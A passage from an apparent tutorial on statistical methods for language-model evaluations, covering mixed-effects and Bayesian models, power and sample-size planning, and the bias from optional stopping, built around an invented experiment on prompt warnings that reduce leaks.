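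A zero estimate is weak evidence that the scenarios are alike. Lukassen and colleagues got singular fits when they added random slopes in their first three experiments, and in one case they take this as confirmation that random intercepts are sufficient. But the fits may be singular only because 60 items with yes-or-no outcomes contain too little information to estimate the slopes.

The usual remedy is to simplify the random-effects structure, removing the correlation first and then, if necessary, the slope. If the slope is removed, analysing the 100 item differences is a useful check on the interval, because their spread includes any variation in the warning's effect across items without requiring a separate estimate of it.

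The model fails in the opposite way when nearly every item always passes or always fails. At temperature 0, five identical answers per item make the estimated variance between items grow without limit. In that case, the simplest remedy is to analyse one answer per item. Something similar probably happened in one of the energy experiments, where the judges ran at temperature 0. The regression for one judge, DeepSeek-R1, gave odds of 794,000 to 1 for a correct answer on a typical item, although the judge was right only about half the time.

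### Only four language models

Four language models are too few to estimate the variance between models, so the safest choice is to treat them as fixed effects and limit the claim to those four. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusions, uses fixed effects for the chatbots and random intercepts for the simulated users and conversations. Lukassen and colleagues also treat their two judges as fixed effects.

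The alternative is to put a prior on the standard deviation between models. This makes the regression easier to fit, but most of the information about how much untested models differ then comes from the prior. A claim about language models in general would therefore depend on an assumption that is hard to test with data from only the four models.

### Non-convergence and simulated data

A convergence warning means the software may have stopped before finding the best estimates. Rescaling the predictors or trying another search algorithm often helps. If several algorithms reach the same likelihood and leak rates, the warning was probably harmless. If they disagree, the data may not support all of the model's terms.

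A regression can converge and still describe the data badly. To check the fit, the researcher can simulate 1,000 datasets from the fitted regression, each time drawing a new deviation for every scenario, calculating the leak probabilities and generating the 4,000 outcomes. If the regression fits well, the real data should look like a typical simulated dataset. Useful quantities to compare are the number of scenarios with no leaks, the number that leak every time, and the largest number of leaks from one scenario.

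These counts can show that item effects don't follow a normal distribution. If 88 scenarios almost never leaked and 12 almost always did, few would leak two or three times in five. A model that assumes a normal distribution tends to predict more scenarios in that middle range. A beta-binomial regression or a model with two classes of scenario may fit better. If the goal is only to estimate an average rate, using each item's average avoids assuming any shape for the distribution.

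Lukassen and colleagues ran simulation checks with the R package DHARMa and found no violations in their first three experiments. DeepSeek-R1's extreme odds came from a regression on data from the second experiment, but the check there covered a regression for both judges together. That combined regression can fit adequately even if one judge's answers cannot support a separate regression.

### Bayesian hierarchical models

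A Bayesian version of the mixed-effects model combines the likelihood with priors for every coefficient and variance. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework and software for such analyses from the UK AI Security Institute. Their first example estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy in coding and reasoning. In simplified form, the model is

$$k_j\sim\text{Binomial}(n_j,p_j),\qquad \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}=\theta_j,\qquad \theta_j\sim\text{Normal}(\mu,\sigma)$$

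where $k_j$ is the number of correct answers out of $n_j$ in domain $j$. The first part is the likelihood. The last part pools the domains by pulling their log-odds towards a shared mean $\mu$, and a smaller $\sigma$ pulls them harder. Both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ have priors of their own.

The software draws thousands of values from the posterior using four separate chains, each a random walk through the possible values. The chains should give similar results, with few or no divergences, which are numerical errors. If so, the computation worked, but the model may still be wrong.

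The estimated accuracies were 47% (95% interval 44% to 49%) from 1,257 coding answers and 84% (83% to 85%) from 6,768 reasoning answers. Luettgau and colleagues note that their intervals are wider than the usual standard errors, which they warn can lead to overconfidence. But they compare 95% intervals with ranges of one standard error on each side of the estimate. Multiplying the standard errors by 1.96 gives practically the same intervals as theirs.

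The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks and finds the same differences as ordinary t-tests. The third uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Agents either always solved or always failed most tasks, and a beta-binomial model predicted the results better than a binomial one. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks. The formal test of reasoning effort is less clear, because the model without reasoning effort also differed in being binomial. Removing reasoning effort from the beta-binomial model would have isolated its contribution.

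#### Fewer than 20 data points

Luettgau and colleagues say that the framework gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Their low-data example has about 10 repeats per task but 11,650 outcomes in total, so pooling can improve the estimate for each small group by using data from many others. The example does not show whether the estimates are still robust when the whole dataset is small.

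The first example's prior shows the risk that, with little data, the prior will largely determine the result. It gives $\sigma$ a half-normal distribution (the positive half of a bell curve) with a scale of 0.1, which puts 95% of the prior below 0.2. Two domains should then differ by only a few percentage points. The real gap was 37 points, but thousands of answers outweighed the prior. If each domain had only 20 answers, with 9 correct in one and 17 in the other, the same prior would shrink the gap from 40 points to about 2, by a rough calculation, while a scale of 1 would leave it at nearly 30.

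#### Many comparisons in one model

Estimating all parameters together in one model does not by itself prevent false alarms. With flat priors, 20 useless warnings would still produce one false alarm on average. Multiple comparisons can therefore still need adjustment, although according to the framework's comparison with conventional methods, joint estimation also makes this unnecessary.

Pooling can help, by an amount that depends on how strongly it shrinks the estimates. If each effect has a standard error $s$ and a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation $\tau$, its 95% credible interval excludes zero only when the observed effect is larger than

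$$1.96\,s\sqrt{1+s^2/\tau^2}$$

If $\tau$ equals $s$, the 20 useless warnings produce 0.1 false alarms on average. If $\tau$ is three times $s$, they produce 0.8, nearly as many as without pooling. In the comparison of Claude and GPT-4o, the intervals for DS-1000, a set of 1,000 coding problems, are almost identical to unpooled intervals, so pooling gave little protection. The regression for the invented experiment doesn't pool its warning effects, and its four planned comparisons still need a correction.

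Luettgau and colleagues also treat two models as equivalent if one's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule makes equivalence easier to claim when a sample is small. If one model leaked in 120 of 1,000 answers and another in 1 of 10, the second interval would run from about 1% to 37% and contain the first. The rule would then treat the models as equivalent, even though the second might leak three times as often. Lukassen and colleagues use a better rule, which requires 95% of the posterior to lie within a fixed range of negligible effects. In their first experiment, only 35% of the posterior for the condition with explanations lay within that range, so they could not claim equivalence.

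### Generalised estimating equations

Researchers who only need average rates can avoid random effects. Generalised estimating equations (GEE) model the log-odds of the average leak rate and treat the correlation within items as a nuisance. Their standard errors extend the clustered formula to regression and remain valid in large samples even if the assumed correlation is wrong. For the invented warning, GEE would estimate the marginal 3.5-fold reduction in the odds rather than the mixed model's conditional 5.5-fold reduction, so researchers using both methods should compare leak rates instead of odds ratios.

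GEE needs many clusters. Even if cluster averages followed a normal distribution, a standard 95% interval would contain the true value 94% of the time with 27 clusters and 86% of the time with four. *Lumen-bench* clusters its standard errors by language model and therefore calls its intervals approximate. The invented experiment could use its 100 scenarios as clusters, but four models are too few. GEE also does not fix separation.

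### Variational approximations

Variational methods replace the posterior with a simpler distribution that is quick to compute. A common version treats the parameters as independent. If two parameters have a normal posterior with correlation $r$, this multiplies each variance by $1-r^2$. At a correlation of −0.8, the standard deviations would be 60% of their correct size.

The intercept and the spread between scenarios are linked in this way. Ignoring the link makes the interval for each parameter too narrow, but it can make the interval for the average rate too wide. For the main result, a variational fit is worth checking against random draws from the full posterior.

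### Choosing the fallback in advance

Any of these failures can force a researcher to change the analysis, and the plan can specify the replacement. In *EduPluginBench*, Kadir (2026) tested whether language models could write educational-software plugins that met a list of safety and privacy rules. He planned to fit a mixed-effects logistic model with a random intercept for each plugin specification, using a variational method. If the fit was singular or unusable, he would switch to GEE clustered by specification and record the reason. If all outcomes were the same, he would report that the model could not be estimated.

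None of the 270 plugins written under each of two prompts met all the requirements, so Kadir reported no odds ratio and noted that two rates of zero do not establish that the prompts are equivalent. Firth's correction would have given an odds ratio of exactly 1, with an interval from about 0.02 to 50. The plugins came from only 30 specifications. If results within a specification were perfectly correlated, Wilson's upper limit for each prompt would be 11%, compared with 1.4% if all 270 plugins were independent.

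Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used a longer list of fallback methods. They compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet, and coded the participants' written responses for features such as frustration. Their main analysis of these yes-or-no codes used a mixed-effects logistic model. If any question had only 0s or only 1s in one condition, they switched to ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. If the mixed model failed for another reason, they tried GEE, then ordinary logistic regression with clustered standard errors, and finally ridge regression.

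Checking for separation first makes sense, but the fallback method was probably used for most rare codes. If a feature appears in 5% of responses and a question has five responses in one condition, the chance that none of the five has the feature is 77%. With many questions, at least one such group is almost certain. Zhang and colleagues list an effect and an interval for each feature, but their results table doesn't show which method was used. That information would help, because the methods handle repeated responses by one participant differently.

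Without a declared rule, a researcher can try a second method because the first gave a disappointing result, perhaps without noticing the motive. If the warning had no effect and the two methods' test statistics had a correlation of 0.8, reporting the smaller p-value would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 8%, and adding a third method would raise it further.

In the plan for the invented experiment, the researcher could commit to removing first the correlation and then the slope if the fit is singular, using a penalised fit if a cell is empty, and analysing the 100 item differences if any failure remains. None of the triggers (a variance of zero, an empty cell or a failed search) depends on the p-value. The researcher would also report which step produced the result.

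## Setting the number of items, repeats and models before the run

The analysis plan also has to state how much data to collect, which depends on the claim and the analysis that will support it. The hypothetical design of 100 scenarios, four models and five repeats is large enough for some claims and far too small for others.

### A bound on a rare leak

Suppose a developer wants to claim that an assistant leaks in less than 1% of conversations of some kind, and expects to see no leaks in the test. The upper limit of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval is then $z^2/(n+z^2)$. Setting this to 0.01 and solving for $n$ gives

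$$n=z^2\left(\frac{1}{0.01}-1\right)=3.84\times99=380.3$$

so the test needs 381 items. The one-sided exact bound needs $0.99^n$ to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 items.

A single leak defeats either plan. With one leak in 381 items, Wilson's upper limit rises to 1.5%, and with one leak in 299, the exact bound rises to 1.6%. A more forgiving plan allows for a leak or two from the start:

| Leaks allowed | Items, two-sided Wilson | Items, one-sided exact | Chance of passing the exact plan if the true leak rate is 0.1% |
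|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 381 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 563 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 726 | 628 | 97% |

The smallest plan fails about a quarter of the time even for a model that leaks once in a thousand answers. (Starting with 299 items and going on to 473 after seeing a leak is a different procedure with a higher error rate.)

These numbers are for independent items, so five clean answers to each of 100 scenarios would probably not support the claim. More items are also needed if the judge misses leaks. If it misses a tenth of them, the limit on the judged rate has to be 0.9%, which takes 423 items with Wilson's formula.

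When leaks are not rare, a researcher can plan for an interval of a chosen width. A half-width of $h$ requires roughly $z^2p(1-p)/h^2$ independent answers. Estimating a 12% leak rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 450 items with one answer each, or about 200 items with five answers each.

### Detecting a fall from 12% to 4%

To plan the comparison of model A with and without the warning, the researcher has to assume what share of items will be discordant. Suppose the model leaks on 10% of items only without the warning and on 2% only with it. The discordant share $\psi$ is then 0.12, and the true fall in the leak rate, $d$, is 0.08.

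If the warning did nothing, the observed fall over $n$ items would have a standard error of $\sqrt{\psi/n}$, and the test would call a fall significant above 1.96 standard errors. If the true fall is $d$, the observed falls centre on $d$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(\psi-d^2)/n}$. Four in five of them exceed the threshold when it lies 0.84 standard deviations below $d$. Solving for $n$ gives

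$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}=144.8$$

The comparison therefore needs about 145 items to reach 80%, the conventional minimum power. If each condition used different scenarios, the comparison would need about 177 per condition.

With one answer per condition, the 100 invented scenarios are too few for 80% power. The formula gives 64% power, but the exact McNemar test, which is more conservative, has only 56%. The exact test has 77% power with 145 scenarios and needs about 153 to reach 80%.

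Low power also exaggerates the effects that do reach significance. With 100 items, only unusually large observed falls are significant, so the fall in significant experiments would average about 10 points when the true fall is 8. Model A's p-value of 0.039 doesn't show that its experiment was large enough.

### Underpowered comparisons since 2020

Language-processing researchers largely ignored statistical power until Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined the field's standard tests in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. One of these, MRPC, tests whether a system can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. With its 1,725 items, a new system had to beat the best existing one by about 1.6 percentage points for the comparison to have 80% power, but the published improvements averaged 0.6 points. Using predicted effects and agreement rates, Card and colleagues estimated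 that only 46% of the comparisons they collected had adequate power.

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) applied paired formulas to current leaderboards. On MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were smaller than the test could detect with 80% power. Allowing for dependence within the test's 14 subjects raised the count to six.

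Kotawala also compared paired and unpaired sample sizes for 40 pairs of models on another leaderboard. The paired formula typically gave fewer than half as many questions. The saving is smaller for model A because few scenarios leak in both conditions. In 1,000 resampled experiments on each of three real pairs, the recommended sizes gave power between 77% and 83%, as intended.

Kotawala warns against a common shortcut, which is to take the sample size from an unpaired calculator and multiply it by one minus the correlation. If the calculator includes the variance of only one group, the result is about half what it should be. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut then gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

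Researchers sometimes calculate power after the experiment, using the observed effect. Card and colleagues advise against this because the calculation only restates the p-value. For example, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives an "observed power" of about 50%. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an achieved power above 99% for its main comparison, which adds no information beyond the p-value below 0.001 that it also reports.

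### Miller's formula for items and repeats

The calculation for model A assumed one answer per item and condition. Miller gives a formula that includes repeats. Write $\omega^2$ for the variance between items of the true difference, which would remain even if the researcher could average unlimited answers. Write $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ for the average variance within an item under the two conditions, or for two models. With $R$ answers per item under each, the variance of one item's observed difference is

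$$V=\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{R}$$

and the average over $n$ items has a standard error of $\sqrt{V/n}$. The significance threshold lies $z_{\alpha/2}$ standard errors above zero. For the desired power, it must also lie $z_\beta$ standard errors below the true difference $\delta$, so

$$z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{V/n}=\delta-z_\beta\sqrt{V/n}$$

Collecting the square roots, squaring both sides and rearranging gives

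$$\delta=(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}},\qquad n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,V}{\delta^2}$$

The formula on the left gives the smallest detectable difference for a fixed number of items, and the one on the right gives the number of items needed to detect a chosen difference. For 80% power at the 5% level, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

Miller's first example has $\omega^2=1/9$ and no variance within items. Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes 969 questions, so he suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. His second example has 198 questions and adds a within-item variance of 1/6 for each model. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

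Both examples take $\omega^2$ from the illustration of pairing, where Miller's figure doesn't match his formula. With the corrected value of 1/12, the first example needs 727 questions, and the smallest detectable difference in the second falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. The correction doesn't change the sample-size formula.

### Why more repeats soon stop helping

Repeats reduce only the last two terms of $V$. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest detectable difference is 10.5 points with two answers per question and 8.4 with five, and it would still be 6.6 with unlimited answers. Asking 1,980 different questions once each would lower it to 4.2 points, using the same number of answers per model as asking the 198 questions ten times each.

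Repeats are more useful for the invented warning. Model A's within-item variances are about 0.074 without it and 0.030 with it, while $\omega^2$ is only about 0.010, because the same scenarios tend to be risky in both conditions. For a fall of 8 points, the formula gives:

| Answers per item and condition | Items | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 140 |
| 2 | 77 | 154 |
| 5 | 38 | 190 |
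| 10 | 26 | 260 |

(The 140 differs from the earlier 145 because Miller's formula uses the same variance with and without an effect.) With five repeats, the 100 invented scenarios would be more than enough for this comparison. But $\omega^2$ depends on a few leaks and could easily be three times as large, which would raise the number of items needed from 38 to 63.

The formula also becomes unreliable when it gives a very small number of scenarios, because the normal approximation behind it no longer holds. With unlimited repeats, the formula gives only 13 scenarios, but about a third of random samples of that size would contain none of the kind that usually leak.

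### Dividing a fixed budget

If new items and new answers cost the same, one answer to each of as many items as possible gives the most precise estimate of a generalized leak rate. NIST notes that more trials per item can still increase precision, which matters when new items are expensive. Writing a realistic scenario and checking it may take an hour, while another answer costs a few cents. If an item costs as much as $c$ answers, the best number of repeats for estimating one rate is

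$$R=\sqrt{c\,\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}}$$

where $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances within and between items. For model A without the warning, $\mu_w/\sigma_b^2$ is about 2.3. If a scenario costs as much as ten answers, the best number of repeats is 4.8. A budget worth 1,500 answers could then buy:

| Repeats | Items | Standard error of the leak rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | 2.8 |
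| 5 | 100 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.7 |

The best way to spend the budget can change once every item has been used. In an experiment with 200 MMLU items, Messing attributes about 80% of the variance in the estimated score to items. His planning method therefore starts with a pilot of 30 items, then adds the other 170, and only then spends money on more wordings of the prompt. A strategy with one prompt wording stops improving when there are no items left to add.

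When a claim is about a fixed benchmark and every item is already in the test, extra answers should instead go to the items whose results vary. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a budget between tasks and repeats, and uses disagreement between runs on the same task to bound the error. Cheng and colleagues compared this method with uniform random sampling on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, allowing 1,100 outputs for each. The average interval was narrower with their method for all but one of the 16 model configurations, and the median reduction in width was 31%.

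This kind of allocation can go wrong when the pilot is small. An item that gives the same result in three pilot answers may still vary, and a rule that then assigns it no more answers would leave that variation undetected. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that allocation based on a small pilot can be less efficient than equal allocation across groups.

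### Power by simulation

The formulas don't cover the invented mixed-effects regression, with its several models, crossed effects and fallback rules. Card and colleagues describe a general method: generate artificial data with a known effect, analyse them as planned, and count how often the analysis finds the effect. For the invented experiment, the steps are:

1. Choose the coefficients and standard deviations. For model A, these could be an intercept of −3.0, a warning effect of −1.7, a standard deviation of 2 between scenarios and one of 0.8 for the warning's effect.
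2. Choose the numbers of items and repeats, and draw new deviations for every item and every pair of item and model.
3. Calculate each leak probability, draw the 0s and 1s, and flip some of them if the judge makes errors.
4. Fit the planned regression, applying the fallback rules if it fails.
5. Record a detection if the planned test is significant and the estimated effect has the right sign.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at least 1,000 times. The share of detections is the estimated power.
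7. Repeat the whole procedure with other sizes and assumptions, and once with no effect at all.

With 1,000 simulated datasets, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The run without an effect checks the false-positive rate. If the test is significant in 9% of those datasets instead of 5%, it needs fixing before its power can be interpreted. The simulations also show how often the regression fails to converge at the planned sample size.

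The R package simr automates the simulation and refitting. NIST's AI 800-3 report recommends combining mixed-effects models with simulation-based power analysis, according to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend. In Python, Chandrahas's evalci can simulate a comparison of two models whose results are correlated through shared item difficulty, but he describes its correlation setting as simplified and only indicative.

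Card and colleagues used this approach for studies in which people rate generated text. Their simulation needed seven assumed values. The most common design at a 2019 conference had 100 items with three ratings each. With the variation in most of their datasets, this design had adequate power to detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The answer depends on the simulation's assumptions. If the simulation draws scenario effects from a normal distribution and fits a regression that assumes the same, it cannot show what happens when a few scenarios are far worse than a normal distribution would produce. Generating some datasets from two distinct classes of scenario would test that case.

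### Claims about models in general

Suppose the claim is that warnings reduce leaks in language models generally. With $M$ models, $N$ items and $R$ repeats, the variance of the average effect is

$$\frac{\tau_M^2}{M}+\frac{\tau_I^2}{N}+\frac{\tau_{IM}^2}{MN}+\frac{\mu}{MNR}$$

Here $\tau_M^2$ and $\tau_I^2$ are the variances of the warning's effect between models and between items, $\tau_{IM}^2$ is the variance specific to combinations of the two, and $\mu$ is the noise in one difference between answers. More repeats reduce only the last term, more items reduce every term except the first, and only more models reduce the first term, $\tau_M^2/M$.

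With four models, the interval for the invented warning's average effect on models in general was 0.2 to 13.8 points. Part of that width is noise from having only 100 scenarios. Unlimited scenarios and repeats would remove that noise, but the interval would still extend about 4.4 points either side of the average. If models in general vary as much as these four did, estimating the average to within 3 points would take about 11 models.

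*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* used six models and rightly describes one correlation across them as inconclusive (−0.16, with an interval from about −0.85 to 0.70). The paper reports that detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 29 models, but suggests at least 15 to 20 for future work. Using 15 to 20 models would give only about 50% to 60% power.

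An experiment can produce many outcomes and still include too few models. *AMEL* (2026) tested whether earlier messages in a conversation bias a language model's judgments. It collected 8,387 bias scores from 63 items and used the design effect to reduce these to about 870 effective observations. That calculation accounts for correlation between scores from the same item, but not between scores from the same model. The intraclass correlation is lower for models (0.026) than for items (0.066), but correlation within models increases the variance more because each model contributed at least 402 scores. For a claim about models in general, accounting for both sources of correlation leaves at most about 420 effective observations.

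### Pilot data and uncertain assumptions

Every sample size depends on quantities that nobody knows before the run. For the invented warning, small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumption | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|
| As planned: 10% and 2% discordant | 145 |
| Every scenario that leaks with the warning also leaks without it | 96 |
| No scenario leaks in both conditions | 194 |
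| The warning reduces leaks by 6 points (9% and 3% discordant) | 260 |
| As planned, with a Bonferroni correction for four models | 207 |

The first three rows all have leak rates of 12% and 4%, so knowing both rates exactly would still leave a factor of two.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the number of items needed. If 4 of 30 pilot scenarios were discordant, the 95% interval for the discordant share would run from 5% to 30%. For a fall of 8 points, the required size could then be from 96 to about 360 items. A pilot is more useful for finding unclear prompts and labelling errors. It is a poor basis for choosing the effect size, because a pilot that overestimates the effect by chance leads to an experiment that is too small. It is better to use the smallest effect that would matter to whoever will use the result.

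Earlier results on the same or similar items are often a better source. Card and colleagues suggest estimating agreement between systems from validation data or past results, and using moderate assumptions if neither exists. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) uses an earlier audit of 96 questions to forecast the precision of three designs for testing AI agents that search for evidence. Two of these designs run two searches per question, one with 446 questions and one answer per search, and the other with 174 questions and five answers per search.

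Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how accurate such forecasts are. One of his benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, contains many variants of each school maths problem. The standard deviation of the average score was 2.7 points when he drew 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when he drew ten variants from each of 10 templates. He used a pilot on 15 other original questions to predict this increase. Over 20 ways of splitting the data, the median predicted factor was 3.49 and the median factor measured on new questions was 3.52, though single predictions were off by up to 16%.

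The ordinary design-effect formula predicted only 2.77 because it does not account for Qiu drawing templates from a limited pool. Drawing 100 templates used up much of that pool, which made the average unusually stable. Correcting for this is appropriate for a claim about the pool itself, but a claim about new templates needs the ordinary formula.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, public results from 10 earlier systems predicted the typical effect of using fewer repositories to within 3%, provided at least two repositories were used. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random. The predictions were less reliable for individual systems, whose intraclass correlations mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. They were also poor for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, which corresponds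 to the chance of at least one leak in several answers. Pilot estimates of the intraclass correlation for that measure ranged from 0 to 0.61.

A researcher limited to 100 items can instead calculate the smallest fall in the leak rate that the experiment could detect. With one answer per item and a leak rate of 4% with the warning, that is a fall of about 10.6 percentage points, from 14.6% to 4%. If a smaller fall matters, the researcher can add repeats, test fewer models, or describe the result as an estimate with a wide interval. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for biases that language models don't mention in their reasoning, reports the smallest effects it could detect with between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs, so readers can see which biases the study could have missed.

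Showing that two rates are close usually takes more data than showing that they differ. For model B, with 7% of scenarios discordant and no true difference, an equivalence test with a 3-point margin needs about 670 items for 80% power.

### Ten thousand messages from four templates

*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (Metere, 2026) shows how a very large sample can support a much weaker claim than its size suggests. A runtime is the software that carries out an AI agent's actions, such as sending messages. Metere compared OpenClaw, a popular runtime, with hardened versions that his own firm developed to block messages that look like attacks or contain secrets. Part of the test measured false positives, which are legitimate messages that the software wrongly blocks.

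Metere chose the sample size to get a low upper limit on the false-positive rate. With 100 legitimate messages and no false positives, the Wilson upper limit is 3.7%, so he increased the number to 10,000 in each test cell. The filters blocked none of them, and the limit fell to 0.04%. The arithmetic is correct, but a program generated the 10,000 messages by filling in four templates, so they were not independent examples of legitimate traffic.

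The filters mainly search for fixed patterns, such as the format of a password or a phone number. If a template contains none of these patterns and the inserted details don't create one, all of its messages pass for the same reason. The ten-thousandth message then adds almost no evidence about how the filters would treat a customer's e-mail that quotes an order number resembling a credit card. Metere notes that a million messages per cell would lower the limit to about 0.0004%, but they would come from the same templates.

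Which unit counts as independent depends on the claim. If the claim is about messages that these templates can produce, the unit is the generated message, and the 0.04% limit is valid. If the claim is about legitimate messages in general, the unit is closer to the template, and no false positives in four templates would give a Wilson upper limit of 49%, even if the four were a random sample of message types.

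Metere acknowledges that the result measures how well the filters cover their own patterns and is "not a generalisation claim". But he also compares the 0.04% with the rate at which false alarms would start to tire users in typical traffic, and that comparison requires the result to generalise. He ran a separate test on messages written by language models, with far fewer messages from each model. The open-source version had no false positives, while the certified version wrongly blocked 3.5% of the legitimate messages from one model.

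The large test also shows how one shared cause can affect thousands of outcomes. When Metere switched on a monitor for unusual behaviour, it blocked between 8,472 and all 10,000 of the legitimate messages in each category. The test program was sending about 250 messages a second, and the monitor treats more than 60 a minute from one sender as suspicious. Metere argues that this would not happen at normal speeds, which is plausible. Wilson intervals around those false-positive rates would be extremely narrow, but they would apply only to messages sent at the test program's speed. Supporting a limit of 0.04% for real traffic would require about 10,000 legitimate messages from separate conversations, sent at the speed people normally send them.

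## Why the stopping point must not depend on the results

A planned sample size helps only if the researcher keeps to it. Suppose someone plans 100 scenarios for model A but runs McNemar's test after every 20, intending to stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. The test assumes that the number of scenarios was fixed in advance, but here it depends on the results. Using the results so far to decide whether to collect more data is called optional stopping.

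### How repeated looks produce false alarms

Suppose the warning has no effect. The difference between the two leak rates still drifts up and down by chance as results arrive, and at any one look about 5% of such experiments are past the threshold for significance. Stopping at the first significant result produces false findings more often than testing once at the end, because it also counts experiments that were past the threshold at item 40, for example, but would have drifted back by item 100.

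With two equally spaced looks, each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the looks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 9.75%. The final look reuses the first half of the data, so the two results have a correlation of 0.71 and tend to cross the line together, which brings the total down to 8.3%. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated the rates for more looks in 1969:

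| Equally spaced looks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% |

With continued checking, the false-positive rate climbs towards 100%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who watches a p-value continuously is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. This happens because the difference, measured in standard errors, keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold, though that may take an extremely long time.

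Leaderboards have the same problem. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and recalculated 95% rank intervals 200 times as results came in. Depending on the method, between 30% and 51% of runs contained at least one false statement about the ranking.

The 1969 figures assume a normally distributed test statistic. For rare yes-or-no outcomes, the exact McNemar test starts from a lower error rate, and we can calculate the effect of repeated testing by counting the possible sequences of results. With 12 discordant scenarios, testing after each one raises the error rate from 3.9% to 7.1%. With 20, the rate more than doubles, from 4.1% to 10.7%. The inflation is milder than in the table because a small experiment has few chances to reach significance.

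Simulation gives the rate for any other schedule. This Python program generates experiments with no true effect and 12% discordant scenarios, and tests each after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 scenarios:

```
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import binomtest

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
alarms = 0
for _ in range(10000):
    d = rng.choice([1, -1, 0], size=100, p=[0.06, 0.06, 0.88])
    for n in [20, 40, 60, 80, 100]:
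        b, c = (d[:n] == 1).sum(), (d[:n] == -1).sum()
        if b + c > 0 and binomtest(b, b + c).pvalue < 0.05:
            alarms += 1
            break
print(alarms / 10000)
```

In `d`, 1 marks a scenario that leaks only without the warning, and −1 marks one that leaks only with it. Replacing the list of looks with `[100]` gives the planned test's error rate for comparison.

### What stopping does to an estimate

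Optional stopping also distorts the reported rates. The exact McNemar test can first reach significance at a 6–0 split. If 12% of scenarios are discordant, it takes about 50 scenarios to get six discordant ones, so a researcher who stopped at a 6–0 split would report a fall of about 12 percentage points even if the true fall were zero.

A more extreme case is a red-teamer who questions a model until it leaks and then reports one leak in $N$ answers. If the true leak rate is $p$, the average reported rate is

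$$E\!\left[\frac1N\right]=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac1n\,p(1-p)^{n-1}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\ln\frac1p$$

If the true rate is 1% and collection stops at the first leak, the reported rate averages about 4.7%. Nearly one experiment in ten has its first leak within the first ten answers and so reports a rate of at least 10%, which pulls up the average. Collecting until a fixed number of leaks can still be sound if the analysis accounts for the stopping rule. When the $r$th leak comes at answer $N$, and $r$ is at least 2, the estimate $(r-1)/(N-1)$ is correct on average.

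Stopping after a clean stretch biases the reported leak rate downward. Suppose a developer plans to collect 100 answers but stops at 50 if none has leaked. If the true leak rate is 3%, the average reported rate falls only slightly, to 2.7%. But 22% of these experiments end with no leaks, compared with 5% if every experiment ran to 100 answers.

### Selective restarts

Even if a researcher fixes every run at 100 items, the stopping point still depends on the results if they start again after a bad run. A system that leaks 3% of the time has a probability of $0.97^{100}$, or 4.8%, of producing no leaks in 100 independent items. In ten independent runs, the chance that at least one has no leaks is $1-(1-0.048)^{10}$, or 39%. The exact one-sided upper bound for a run with no leaks is 2.95%, just below the true rate, so a researcher who published only that run would make a false claim despite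 using a correct formula. All ten runs together would contain about 30 leaks in 1,000 answers.

The 39% figure holds if each try uses new scenarios or if all scenarios are equally likely to leak. If every try reuses the same 100 scenarios and three of them always leak, no rerun will be clean. However, researchers usually change something between tries, such as rewording the system prompt, dropping a scenario that seems unfair or switching to a judge that seems more sensible. Each change may well be an improvement, but the process is biased because people look for faults after a disappointing result and accept a pleasing one without checking.

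### Why language-model experiments are especially exposed

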